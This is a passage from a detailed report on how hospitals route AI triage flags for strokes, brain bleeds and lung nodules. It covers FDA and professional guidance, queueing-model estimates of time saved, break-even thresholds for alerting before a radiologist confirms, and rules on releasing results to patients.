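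In an April 2022 letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the FDA warned that some health care providers might not know that this software is only for triage. The FDA cited information from real-world use but did not give a number of cases. It said misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death.

The FDA told providers never to use a flag in place of an imaging physician's interpretation. It also stressed that the software can't rule out an occlusion and that some products don't examine every artery in the brain. In 2018 the agency had listed use for diagnosis among the minor risks of ContaCT, but by 2022 it considered the problem serious enough to warn hospitals across the country.

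A doctor who assumes that no alert means no clot is most likely to be wrong about clots in smaller branches. The 2026 neurovascular review cites a multicentre evaluation in which software detected 69.2% of clots in the second segment of the middle cerebral artery, compared with more than 87% in the first. Doctors do treat these second-segment clots, which accounted for 51 of the 243 thrombectomies in Houston. If doctors sent patients home or delayed the radiologist's reading because no alert had arrived, they could initially miss nearly a third of these clots.

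In July 2023 the FDA added a performance study to the letter and left its recommendations unchanged. That study, *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence* (Kunst, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), tested two FDA-cleared products on consecutive CT angiograms from suspected strokes at two centres and compared the results with the performance the manufacturers had reported in their instructions for use. Consecutive scans are a fairer test than a selected set because they include the difficult cases and the ordinary mix of patients. The FDA had cautioned in the letter that performance in practice may not match the data it sees before clearance.

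### Who should receive an unread result

Professional guidance is more cautious than the federal rule. In May 2026, the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine adopted the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which recommends against communicating or permanently storing AI outputs unless a physician or other "qualified end-user" has incorporated them into the standard reporting workflow.

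The parameter defines a qualified end-user as a licensed practitioner who can interpret medical images without the AI, has training in the AI, and can judge whether its output is valid. The definition doesn't mention radiologists, so it could include a vascular neurologist who regularly reads CT angiograms. However, the parameter also expects users to meet the College's qualifications for the type of scan, and some neurologists may not meet them.

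In its 2026 consultation draft of *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows*, the UK's Royal College of Radiologists prefers hospitals to move an unread scan up the radiologist's worklist if AI detects something critical in it, such as a brain haemorrhage. The radiologist may then decide to send a critical alert, so doctors outside radiology would normally hear about the finding after a radiologist has looked at it.

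The draft also calls for AI analysis to finish before a radiologist starts reading, a standard that was already in the first edition, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. releases guidance on integrating AI into radiology workflow*. In the workflow the College describes, a message that the analysis is complete moves the scan onto the reporting worklist. This adds only a few minutes when the software works. A hospital that builds its system this way would need to make sure urgent scans still reach the radiologist when the software fails.

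Taken literally, the American parameter conflicts with the use the FDA authorised in 2018. A phone alert to a stroke specialist communicates an AI output before anyone has put it into the reporting workflow. The conflict is smaller if the alert is only a request to look at the scan, which is how the FDA described ContaCT's alerts, adding that they were not for diagnosis. The specialist then checks the images, as a qualified user should under the parameter, and the radiologist still writes the report.

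This interpretation requires the specialist to see the images properly. ContaCT's phone preview was compressed, and under its labelling, specialists were to use a diagnostic viewer before making decisions about care. A neurologist at home at 2:12 a.m. may have only the phone. The neurologist could reasonably ask the team to get ready based on the preview, since the team can stand down if the artery turns out to be open. The procedure itself should wait until a qualified person has seen the full images.

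The conflict is harder to resolve when a brain haemorrhage flag goes to a general emergency physician. Some emergency physicians can recognise a large bleed on a head CT, but far fewer could reliably tell a thin layer of blood from the thickened membranes that often cause false flags. A physician who can't make that distinction has to rely on the PPV and may act on a false flag. The alert is then worthwhile only if false flags do less harm than waiting for the radiologist. Most patients would be even less able to check the result.

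Job titles are therefore a poor way to decide who gets alerts. A hospital could instead ask whether the recipient can read this type of scan, can open the full images when the alert arrives, and knows which findings the software covers. Many stroke specialists would qualify for alerts on angiograms, while a general physician might not qualify for any type of scan. The hospital could send other doctors the alert once a radiologist had confirmed it.

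Under the parameter, practices should consider whether to send AI results straight into the patient's record and whether to give other members of the care team direct access to them. A practice may also use triage software for diagnosis "off-label", meaning outside its cleared purpose, if the practice has made an informed decision to do so. The practice and its physicians remain responsible for the care they provide.

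### The attempt to reduce federal review

Hospitals that send parallel alerts depend partly on the FDA's checks of the software, because the first person to see a flag may not be a radiologist. Before a manufacturer can sell such software, the FDA normally has to find it substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, through a process known as 510(k). In October 2025 the FDA received a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai, an Australian company, to exempt triage software and several types of detection and diagnosis software from this process. A manufacturer could qualify for the triage exemption only if it already had a cleared triage product.

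In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, Harrison.ai argues that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. The company blames regulation for this low use of AI. Under its proposal, exempt manufacturers would have had to monitor their products after sale and distribute them only to sites with suitable training.

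In its reply of February 24, the American College of Radiology (2026) neither backed the petition nor rejected it outright. It said its members worried that hospitals would have to check more of the software themselves without being paid for it, which small practices might not manage. If the FDA granted the exemption, the College wanted it to apply only to products similar to those for which the manufacturer already had clearance. It also wanted manufacturers and hospitals to take part in an independent national registry of AI performance.

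The College was particularly concerned that labelling sometimes describes the intended users too vaguely to separate trained physicians from other staff, and that this can lead to misuse. It wanted the main users to be able to interpret the images without the software, such as radiologists and other physicians in imaging specialties. This group is narrower than the parameter's definition suggests and might not include a stroke neurologist.

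The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition. It argued that AI can fail without any visible malfunction, for instance by missing a finding or giving a scan the wrong priority, and that a company's success with one product doesn't guarantee success with the next.

The FDA denied the petition on April 1, 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the more than 45 public comments opposed it. The agency had looked back at all the products it cleared over several years in one category of this software. It had put every application on hold, always partly because of problems with performance tests or results, even though many of the manufacturers had earlier authorisations.

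The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice if a product became less safe or effective. It pointed out that the true diagnosis may not be known until after an AI error has misled someone. This concern is stronger when parallel alerts go to doctors who can't read the scan, because those doctors are even less likely to notice an error.

Triage software still needs FDA clearance before sale. The FDA cleared a Harrison.ai triage product on March 3, 2026, about three months after receiving the application, according to the agency's record for *Annalise Enterprise* (2026). For later updates, the FDA suggested that manufacturers use predetermined change control plans, which let them make specified changes that the agency has authorised in advance.

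## What waiting for confirmation costs and when it is worth it

Holding back AI flags until a radiologist confirms them delays the news of every true finding. The scan has to wait for a radiologist, who then has to read it and reach the treating doctor.

### Queueing, reading and calling

In Mardin, Damar and colleagues found that the software took about 12 minutes and the signed report about 71, so confirmation could make patients wait up to 59 minutes longer on average. The fastest report took 28 minutes, while the slowest AI result took 18.6.

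The delay was much shorter at UT Southwestern in Dallas, where O'Neill, Xi and colleagues (2020) studied head CTs in *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence*. Without a flag, a scan there typically waited 15.75 minutes in the worklist and took another 4.8 minutes to read, according to *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, a review of 48 studies by Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024). The software needed less than a minute, so waiting for a radiologist would have delayed the alert by roughly 20 minutes. About three-quarters of that was queueing, which the Dallas team called the "major bottleneck", according to Radiology Business' *Artificial intelligence prioritizes radiologists' CT work list, reducing turnaround and wait times*.

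An earlier alert helps the patient only if the next step in care also happens earlier. At the university hospital in Basel, radiologists phone the emergency department before they write the report. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images* (Seyam, Weikert and colleagues, 2022) compared times there before and after the hospital introduced haemorrhage detection software. Before the software, the emergency department heard about a bleed 70 minutes after the scan on average and asked for a specialist consultation at 166 minutes. With the software, those times were 63 and 163 minutes. The consultation times are very uncertain, but they suggest that more time passed after the radiologist's call than before it.

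### When flags only reorder the worklist

A hospital can shorten the wait without sending doctors unconfirmed flags by getting radiologists to open flagged scans first. The Dallas team first had the software show a pop-up on a side monitor, then mark the scan in the worklist, and finally move marked scans up the list. Seyam and colleagues note that turnaround did not improve until the software reordered the list. In that last phase, flagged scans waited 12.01 minutes.

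That is less than four minutes shorter than the 15.75 minutes for unflagged scans. The result also compares flagged with unflagged scans, according to the abstract reproduced by the manufacturer, Aidoc, so it doesn't show how long the same kind of patient waited before the change. Bhalla and O'Connor (2021), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*, pointed out that the Dallas study covered only head CTs without contrast dye and left out scans from outside normal hours, Health Imaging reports. A real worklist mixes many kinds of scan, and someone has to decide whether a suspected brain bleed goes ahead of a chest X-ray with two suspected problems.

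The largest prospective test of a pop-up alert found no benefit. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) covered 9,954 head CTs at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Scans with a bleed took 147.1 minutes to report without AI and 149.9 minutes with it. Radiologists' sensitivity was 98.6% without AI and 98.9% with it.

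Several other studies report far larger time savings. Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018), in *Advanced machine learning in action*, used software at Geisinger, an American health system, to upgrade routine head CTs to urgent when it detected a bleed. Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, compared flagged and unflagged head CTs in Chicago. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, examined 11,252 CT scans for suspected lung clots, also in Chicago. Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, had eight radiologists in Singapore read the same 1,054 chest X-rays twice, first in order of arrival and later in an order set by AI.

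| Study | What the software did | Time measured | Comparison | Flagged or with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | Moved flagged scans up | Median wait until opened | 15.75 min | 12.01 min |
| Savage and colleagues | Showed a pop-up | Mean time to report, bleeds | 147.1 min | 149.9 min |
| Seyam and colleagues | Showed a pop-up | Mean time from scan to call, bleeds | 70 min | 63 min |
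| Arbabshirani and colleagues | Upgraded routine scans to urgent | Median time to interpretation | 512 min | 19 min |
| Ginat, emergency | Flagged scans on the worklist | Mean wait until opened | 85 min | 72 min |
| Ginat, outpatients | Flagged scans on the worklist | Mean wait until opened | 674 min | 70 min |
| Thompson and colleagues, working hours | Moved flagged scans up | Mean time to first report, lung clots | 68.9 min | 46.7 min |
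| Thompson and colleagues, off-hours | Moved flagged scans up | Mean time to first report, lung clots | 44.8 min | 42.0 min |
| Sridharan and colleagues, critical X-rays | Reordered the list and drafted reports | Median time from start of reading session | 563 min | 19 min |

Results vary partly because a pop-up works only if the radiologist notices it and changes the reading order. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, cites Momin and colleagues' analysis of 38 studies, in which active reordering of the worklist cut turnaround time by 43.7% and passive notifications cut it by 7.6%.

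Flagging also does less for emergency scans, which are already near the front of the list. In Ginat's study, the 13-minute difference for emergency patients was not statistically significant, while flagged outpatient scans waited about ten hours less than unflagged ones. The Geisinger software similarly moved scans with bleeds out of a routine queue in which scans waited more than eight hours. These larger time savings are weak evidence of what a flag would do for a patient already in the emergency department.

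Some of the most striking results also reflect more than triage. The Singapore radiologists used AI to draft their reports in the second round, and the median time for normal X-rays fell too, from 672 to 64 minutes. The 45-minute gap between critical and normal films in the second round is a better measure of the new reading order's effect, since there was no clear gap in the first. Only 28 films were critical, and times were measured from the start of the radiologist's session, so they exclude any earlier wait.

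*Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists' workflow* (2025) avoids part of this problem by measuring reading order. At a hospital in Seoul, two radiologists began to see a probability of bleeding beside each head CT in their worklist. Scans with a bleed moved from about seventh to about second in the day's reading order. Turnaround time fell by about 40% for these scans and just as much for scans without a bleed, so something other than the new order must have sped up the work.

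Wenderott and colleagues pooled 12 of the 48 studies they reviewed in three separate analyses and found no significant effect of AI on how long tasks took. They rated only one of the 45 non-randomised studies as having a low risk of bias. A hospital therefore can't assume it will get the time savings reported in the literature.

### Why a busy queue gains more

A simple calculation shows how much depends on workload. Suppose one radiologist receives five scans an hour at random times and needs ten minutes on average for each, with reading times that also vary at random (an exponential distribution). The radiologist is busy for 50 minutes of each hour, so the traffic intensity ρ, the share of time spent reading, is 5/6. If the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, the average wait before a scan is opened is:

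W = 10 × ρ / (1 − ρ) = 50 minutes

The radiologist has ten spare minutes an hour, but the wait is still this long because scans sometimes arrive in clusters and some take much longer than ten minutes to read.

Now suppose software flags 10% of the scans, and the radiologist always takes flagged scans next, after finishing the current one. Flagged scans then occupy one-twelfth of the radiologist's time (ρ_F = 1/12), and the average waits become:

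Flagged scans: W_F = 10 × ρ / (1 − ρ_F) = 9.1 minutes

Other scans: W_U = W_F / (1 − ρ) = 54.5 minutes

The average wait over all scans is still 50 minutes, because reordering the list doesn't reduce the work. The wait is 41 minutes shorter for each flagged scan and about four and a half minutes longer for each of the nine others. Those others include the scans with findings that the software missed. If its sensitivity is 90%, patients with the finding wait 13.6 minutes on average, but the one in ten whose finding is missed waits 54.5 minutes.

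Keeping everything else the same and changing only the number of scans gives these results:

| Scans per hour | Average wait without AI | Flagged scans | Other scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 min | 5.3 min | 10.5 min |
| 4 | 20 min | 7.1 min | 21.4 min |
| 5 | 50 min | 9.1 min | 54.5 min |
| 5.5 | 110 min | 10.1 min | 121.1 min |

A flag saves less than five minutes at three scans an hour but 100 minutes at five and a half scans an hour. Two hospitals with the same software and similar patients could therefore publish opposite conclusions about flagging if their scan rates differ.

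*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) describes QuCAD, a more detailed model that FDA researchers developed. The model allows for several radiologists, different reading times and emergency cases that go ahead of everything else. It also assumes that a radiologist stops reading the current scan as soon as a flag arrives. In the five-scan example, these interruptions would cut the wait for flagged scans from 9.1 minutes to less than one minute and raise the wait for the others to 55.5 minutes.

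QuCAD predicts that patients with the finding wait about 36 minutes less when there is one radiologist, reads take ten minutes, traffic intensity is 0.8 and the software has typical accuracy. The paper also mentions a saving of "about an hour" at this traffic level, but that can't be right, because the average wait without the software would be only 40 minutes. In a quiet department, the saving shrinks to a few minutes.

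The Chicago lung-clot study tested the QuCAD model against real data. A new scan of any type arrived every 2.17 minutes on average during working hours and every 3.19 minutes off-hours. Assuming three radiologists, QuCAD predicted savings of 29.6 minutes during working hours and 2.1 minutes off-hours. The actual savings were 22.2 minutes during working hours and 2.8 minutes off-hours, though the off-hours saving was not statistically significant.

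The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the hospital had no record of how many radiologists were available at any moment. The team estimated three or four, and with four the model predicts almost no saving during working hours. The team also dropped 5,327 of the 16,579 scans because their recorded completion times came after their reports. Still, the study offers a plausible explanation for why triage helped in the daytime and not at night. A smaller hospital with a single radiologist on duty at night could easily see the reverse.

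Reordering can also delay other emergencies. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extended QuCAD to several diseases and programs at once. In one simulation, software flagged blocked brain arteries but not subdural haemorrhages (bleeds between the brain and the skull). At the setting that saved stroke patients the most time, patients with a subdural haemorrhage waited up to about 15 minutes longer. When the software raised many more false flags, their delay grew to about 50 minutes.

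The time saved for each stroke patient with a blocked artery was always greater than the delay for each patient with a subdural haemorrhage. However, the simulated hospital had about four patients with a haemorrhage for every one with a blocked artery, so the total delay could still be considerable.

Some systems also move scans that look normal to the end of the list. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, warn that a critical finding the software misses could then wait dangerously long. A hospital can limit this risk by capping how long any scan may be pushed back.

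### A rule for alerting early

Whether to alert the doctor before confirmation depends on how often the flag is right and what happens in each case. Let p be the positive predictive value of the flag. Let b be the benefit, for a patient who has the finding, of the doctor acting on the flag instead of waiting for the radiologist. Let c be the harm that a false alert does before the radiologist corrects it. Alerting early is better on average if:

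p × b > (1 − p) × c

The two sides are equal when p = c / (b + c), so this is the lowest PPV at which an early alert is worthwhile. This threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. If a false alert does as much harm as a true one does good, more than half of the flags must be right. If it does three times as much harm, more than 75% must be right. If it does a tenth as much, just over 9% is enough.

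The benefit b of an early alert depends on how long confirmation takes. If a radiologist can confirm a flag in two minutes, an early alert gains the patient only two minutes, so the flag has to be very reliable to justify alerting early. Speeding up confirmation therefore weakens a hospital's case for parallel alerts.

So far the rule assumes that the radiologist is always right. In fact, a confirming radiologist will sometimes reject a true finding. Let r be the share of true flags that this happens to, and let m be the benefit those patients lose because nobody treats them until much later. The break-even PPV becomes:

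p = c / ((1 − r) × b + r × m + c)

In Alabama, radiologists missed a little over 1% of bleeds, which gives a rough estimate of r, though they may have missed flagged and unflagged bleeds at different rates. If r is 1%, b and c are both 1, and a wrongly rejected bleed harms the patient 20 times as much as an ordinary delay, the break-even PPV falls from 50% to 46%.

This correction probably overstates the benefit of early alerts. The bleeds that radiologists miss tend to be subtle, so many may do less harm. An early alert also protects these patients only if the doctor keeps pursuing the finding after the radiologist reports no bleed, and most doctors presumably would not. On the other hand, a radiologist may mistakenly confirm a false flag, and then waiting does not prevent the harm.

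### Three cases

There is some evidence about b for a **stroke alert to a specialist**. Thompson and colleagues' 2023 paper cites a meta-analysis in which 39 more of every 1,000 patients had less disability for every 15 minutes sooner they were treated. At that rate, an early alert that saves 11 minutes, as in the Houston trial, helps about 29 of every 1,000 patients with a blocked artery. This estimate favors the early alert, because the trial did not test quick confirmation.

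A false alert usually takes up a few minutes of a stroke specialist's time. If every 1,000 false alerts did as much harm as making one patient more disabled, for example by distracting the specialist from someone else, alerts would be worthwhile if more than about 3% of flags were right. In the example based on ContaCT's test results, 48% of flags were right.

The answer changes if a radiologist can confirm the clot in three minutes and every alert brings in the whole procedure team. The benefit drops to about eight patients in 1,000. If each false alarm does ten times as much harm, the break-even PPV rises to 56%, and confirmation is the better choice. The hospital's response to an alert can therefore matter as much as the software's accuracy.

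The benefits and harms are more evenly balanced for a **bleed alert to the ordering physician**. The physician could use the extra time to lower the patient's blood pressure, reverse a blood thinner or call a neurosurgeon. But a false flag might lead the physician to withhold a clot-dissolving drug or reverse a blood thinner that the patient needs. No good estimates of these effects exist, so suppose that acting an hour earlier on a true bleed does 2 units of good and a false alert does 3 units of harm.

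The break-even PPV is then 60%. The software in the US teleradiology service has a PPV of 21%, far below break-even, while Aidoc's product in Stockholm is above it at 80%. If the hospital cuts the wait for confirmation from an hour to ten minutes and the benefit shrinks in proportion, the break-even PPV rises to 90%, which is higher than either product's PPV.

A **lung nodule message to a patient** is hardly ever worth sending before a radiologist confirms the finding. A nodule is a small spot on the lung that occasionally turns out to be cancer, and doctors usually follow it up over weeks or months. Hearing about it a few hours sooner helps the patient almost not at all, while a false message can cause needless fear. If the benefit of a correct early message is a tenth of the harm of a false one, about 91% of flags must be right for the benefits to equal the harms. In Singapore, radiologists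 and the software disagreed about nodules on 22% of the X-rays, compared with 1% for collapsed lungs.

| Alert | Benefit b | Harm c | Break-even PPV | PPV in the examples | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, specialist only, 11 minutes saved | 29 | 1 | 3% | 48% | Alert |
| Stroke, whole team, 3 minutes saved | 8 | 10 | 56% | 48% | Confirm |
| Bleed, physician, 60 minutes saved | 2 | 3 | 60% | 21% to 80% | Depends on product and patients |
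| Bleed, physician, 10 minutes saved | 0.33 | 3 | 90% | 21% to 80% | Confirm |
| Nodule, patient, a few hours saved | 0.1 | 1 | 91% | Unknown | Confirm |

All the harms in the table are assumptions, as are the benefits in the last three rows. The stroke rows count patients per 1,000, while the others use arbitrary units, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared.

For nodules, catching findings that radiologists wrongly reject could be a stronger reason to message patients early than speed. If radiologists wrongly reject 5% of true nodules and each such error does the patient 20 units of harm, the break-even PPV drops from 91% to 48%. But patients would get this benefit only if they challenged the radiologist's report. Having a second radiologist check rejected flags would protect them more directly, without frightening patients whose flags are false.

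### Designs between an immediate alert and a full wait

In **rapid confirmation**, the radiologist quickly checks only the flagged images, only for the flagged finding, and reads the rest of the scan later. Seyam and colleagues propose a simple version in which the system prompts the radiologist to confirm the finding, then automatically notifies the other teams. False flags did not disrupt radiologists' work in Basel, because they were easy to recognise.

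In the example with five scans an hour, the radiologist would get one flag every two hours. If each quick look takes two minutes and the radiologist finishes the current scan first, the doctor gets an answer about 11 minutes after the flag. If the radiologist interrupts the current scan, the doctor gets an answer in about two minutes, but according to the Seoul paper, interruptions can lead to diagnostic errors.

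The quick looks add only one minute of work an hour, but a radiologist this busy has little spare time. If the quick looks don't shorten the later full readings, the average wait for a full reading rises from 50 to about 57 minutes. A second radiologist who handled only the flags could prevent this increase, if the hospital could afford one.

The hospital can send the treating doctor **a provisional alert marked as unconfirmed** at once, before a radiologist has checked the finding. This works best if the hospital also specifies what the doctor may do in the meantime. The break-even rule applies to each action separately, and the harm from a false alert varies widely between them. Keeping a patient in the emergency department, examining them again or phoning the radiologist does little harm if the flag is wrong, but withholding a clot-dissolving drug or reversing a blood thinner can do a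 great deal. Even a flag with a PPV of 21% might justify the first group of actions, while the second should wait for a radiologist or another doctor who can read the scan.

But a busy doctor may skip the label and treat the flag as a diagnosis, the kind of misuse the FDA warned about in 2022. The system also has to follow every alert with a second message confirming or withdrawing it. With a PPV of 21%, it would withdraw nearly four in five alerts, and doctors would probably soon stop acting on new ones.

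With **automatic escalation**, the flag goes to the radiologist first, and the system contacts someone else if nobody has opened the scan within a set time. In the same example, if flagged scans move to the front of the queue, about 21% would still be unopened after 15 minutes and 5% after 30. If they stay in the ordinary queue, 65% would be unopened after 15 minutes, so a time limit would then be of little use.

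The table compares the designs for this radiologist, assuming half of the 12 flags a day are correct, the workload is constant around the clock, and calls take no time.

| Design | Average time from flag to doctor | False alerts reaching doctors each day |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate alert, with or without an "unconfirmed" label | 0 min | 6 |
| Quick look, interrupting the current scan | 2 min | Almost none |
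| Quick look, after the current scan | 11 min | Almost none |
| Flagged scans first, with a 15-minute limit | 15 min | About 1 |
| Flagged scans first, full reading | 19 min | Almost none |
| Order of arrival, full reading | 60 min | Almost none |

Most of the delay in the last row comes from the queue, not from confirmation. The hospital can remove two-thirds of the delay by moving flagged scans to the front, without sending any unconfirmed alerts. Confirming with a quick look removes most of the rest. Rapid confirmation is therefore the best default for bleed alerts to physicians who can't read the scan themselves, wherever a radiologist is available.

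A time limit on confirmation is a useful backup because the radiologist may be performing a procedure, handling another emergency or disconnected from the system. When the limit passes, the alert should go first to another radiologist, if there is one. If no radiologist responds, the ordering physician should get a provisional alert, because the wait may now be long enough to justify acting on an unconfirmed flag. The hospital can set the limit using its own records of how long flagged scans stay unopened, and it should check nights separately because only one radiologist may be on duty then.

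## Telling patients directly

Once a radiologist confirms a finding and signs the report, an American patient can often read it within minutes, sometimes before the ordering physician does. Federal rules against information blocking, which means interfering with lawful access to electronic health information, have made this normal. The rules implement the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and took effect in April 2021. They deal mainly with finished results, and it is much less clear how they apply to an AI flag that no radiologist has checked.

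### How patients get signed reports

According to *FAQ Topics* (2021), guidance from ONC, the federal health IT office, a hospital doesn't have to publish results on its own initiative but must respond promptly when a patient asks for them. Hospitals often go slightly further and treat the rules as an order to release every result at once. In practice, the patient may be able to see a result as soon as the ordering physician can.

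A hospital that delays all reports so that doctors can review them first is probably interfering with access, according to the American College of Radiology's *Information Blocking Overview Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). Federal investigators decide case by case whether interference is a violation, and a health care provider breaks the rules only if it knows that the practice is unreasonable and likely to interfere. Penalties for providers are tied mostly to Medicare incentive programmes, while software developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The exception for preventing harm normally requires a risk of physical harm, so a hospital can't usually hold back a report just because it may upset or confuse the patient.

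Hardner (2026) writes in *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* that patients now view 44% of radiology reports before the ordering doctor does. The figure comes from *Patient Access of Their Radiology Reports* (Pollock, Petty and colleagues, 2024), a study of 1,188,692 outpatient examinations at the Mayo Clinic from 2021 and 2022. In the first year, Mayo held each finished report for 36 hours before putting it in the portal, and in the second it released reports immediately.

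| Measure | 36-hour hold | Immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the patient opened before the ordering doctor | 18.5% | 44.0% |
| Reports the patient opened at all | 77.5% | 80.4% |
| Median time from finished report to patient's first look | 45.0 hours | 5.5 hours |

The 44% figure comes from outpatients at one health system, most of whose scans were presumably routine, so it may not apply to brain haemorrhages. The study also relied on when doctors opened or acknowledged reports in the electronic record, so a doctor who had already heard the result by telephone could still be counted as learning it after the patient.

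Emergency patients and inpatients take longer than outpatients to open their reports. A later Mayo study, *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act* (Pollock, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), counted only reports that patients opened within a day of release. Under immediate release, the median delay was 2.8 hours for emergency patients and inpatients and 1.1 hours for outpatients. The treating team will usually have spoken to an emergency patient with a confirmed bleed before the patient opens the report.

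ONC's *FAQ Topics* entry on delays accepts that a hospital may hold back a result when the patient has asked it to. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a formal exception for such preferences, but it moved to withdraw the proposal in December 2025. *The Rise and Withdrawal of the Requestor Preferences Exception*, an analysis by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that the American College of Radiology urged the department to keep it.

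Some states require a delay for particularly distressing results. A Texas law in force since September 2025 bars electronic release of a radiology report until the third day after it is final if the report is reasonably likely to show cancer. The same delay applies to tests that may reveal a genetic marker. California also holds back reports of new or recurrent cancer, according to RSNA's *Radiology Adjusts to The 21st Century Cures Act*. Federal rules allow these delays, but only for as long as state law requires them.

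These state laws are meant to allow time for a doctor to give patients the news in person. An automatic message to a patient about an AI-flagged lung nodule would defeat that purpose, whether or not the flag legally counts as a radiology report.

### Why releasing a flag is different

ONC gives draft notes and laboratory results awaiting confirmation as examples of information that a hospital may reasonably withhold until it is final. But if someone uses unfinished data to make a health care decision about the patient, the data becomes part of the health information that the rules protect, according to another entry in ONC's *FAQ Topics* (2021).

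The guidance doesn't mention AI flags, but this condition could easily cover some of them. Suppose the software flags a bleed and the emergency physician calls a neurosurgeon because of it. The flag has influenced the patient's care, so the patient may well have a right to see it on request, even if the radiologist later finds no bleed. The patient's claim is weaker if the flag only moved the scan up the worklist. A hospital that sends parallel alerts to doctors should therefore expect some patients to be able to obtain the flags too.

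Giving patients a flag when they ask for it is still very different from sending it automatically. A flag names one suspected problem, and most patients can't check it against the images. A signed report covers the whole scan, and the radiologist who wrote it can explain that a spot on the liver is probably a harmless cyst.

Automatic messages could mislead many people. If every flag in the US teleradiology service described earlier had triggered a message to the patient, nearly four in five recipients would have read about a possible bleed they didn't have. Many of the patients with a bleed would already have been in an emergency department, and some would have been too ill to read a message.

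Outpatients are a harder case because they may have gone home by the time the software finishes. A warning about a dangerous condition could reach them hours before anyone opens the scan. But emergencies are rarer among outpatients, so a larger share of their warnings would usually be false, and programs that check for many findings at once would add more false warnings.

The American College of Radiology makes the same distinction for patients in its undated handout *Patient-Friendly AI-Generated Summaries of Radiology Reports*. The first part covers AI summaries, which restate a radiologist's final report in plain language. The programs that write them don't examine the images, and the radiologist's report remains the official record. The handout warns that a summary can contain mistakes and refers patients with questions to their provider or radiologist.

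The second part covers AI that reads images without a doctor. The College tells patients that the FDA has not authorised any device to interpret radiology images on its own. It warns that such AI may miss important findings, lack relevant clinical information, cause unnecessary worry and give no clear guidance on what to do next. The College has a professional interest in keeping radiologists involved, but the accuracy figures for haemorrhage software support its concern about missed findings, and the number of false flags makes its concern about unnecessary worry plausible.

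### Programmes that already contact patients

Northwestern Medicine, an 11-hospital system in Illinois, has used software since December 2020 to find follow-up recommendations in radiology reports. The software processes the text of the report, not the images, within three minutes of the radiologist signing it. It then alerts the ordering physician, who can order the suggested test from the alert or give a reason for not ordering it. Seven days later, the patient receives a letter through the portal, or by post if they have no active account. The letter mentions a finding that may need follow-up and asks the patient to contact their physician if they haven't already discussed it.

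Radiology Business reports that the software screened more than 570,000 imaging studies in its first 13 months and flagged about 5% of them for lung findings, or 70 a day. Its positive predictive value was 90%, which implies about seven mistaken flags a day. Physicians interacted with nearly 5,000 alerts, roughly one in six, and the system tracked more than 2,400 follow-ups to completion. Some physicians may have arranged follow-up without using the alert, and some repeat scans wouldn't have been due yet. Even so, the low response shows why Northwestern might not want to rely on physicians alone.

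A radiologist has confirmed the finding before Northwestern's software processes it, and the physician has a week to act before the system notifies the patient. If the software misreads the report, the physician can find the mistake by opening the report. Follow-up nurses handle patients who don't use the portal or have no Northwestern physician, according to Medical Xpress' *Using AI to solve one of health care's most enduring problems* (2022).

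Griffin Health, a smaller system in Connecticut, adds a navigator, a trained radiologic technologist, to the process. Software from the American company Inflo Health searches radiology reports for lung nodules and prepares a daily list of patients. The navigator checks whether each patient has already had the recommended follow-up, including at hospitals outside Griffin. If not, the navigator calls the patient's primary care office. Patients without a primary care doctor get a direct call and help finding one.

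This takes more work than an automatic letter, but the navigator can remove people who don't need a message. TechTarget's *Griffin Health combines AI & navigation in lung nodule follow-up program* gives no figures on missed follow-ups or cancers found, so the two programmes' results can't be compared. Griffin did learn to involve primary care doctors from the start, because it launched the programme without them and had to explain it to them afterwards.

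The programmes at Northwestern and Griffin start from a radiologist's written report. In NOTIFY-1, a randomised quality improvement project at Stanford, AI examined the scans themselves, checking chest CTs from 2014 to 2019 for calcium in the heart's arteries. This calcium is a sign of heart disease that often appears on scans done for other reasons. Doctors can respond by prescribing a statin, which lowers cholesterol and the risk of a heart attack.

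The algorithm found calcium in 424 of the 2,113 patients who met the initial criteria. After checking their charts, the researchers excluded many of these patients, leaving 194 for random assignment. A radiologist reviewed the scans of these 194 and confirmed calcium in 173 (89.2%). Without this check, the algorithm's unconfirmed result would have stood for the other 21.

Of the 173 patients with confirmed findings, the project notified 86, along with their primary care clinicians, and gave the other 87 usual care. The notification included an image of the patient's calcium and advice from treatment guidelines. Within six months, 51.2% of the notified group had a statin prescription, compared with 6.9% of the others. More of the notified group also had tests for coronary artery disease, 15.1% compared with 2.3%. Some of those tests may have been useful, but the project was too small to show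 whether notification prevented heart attacks.

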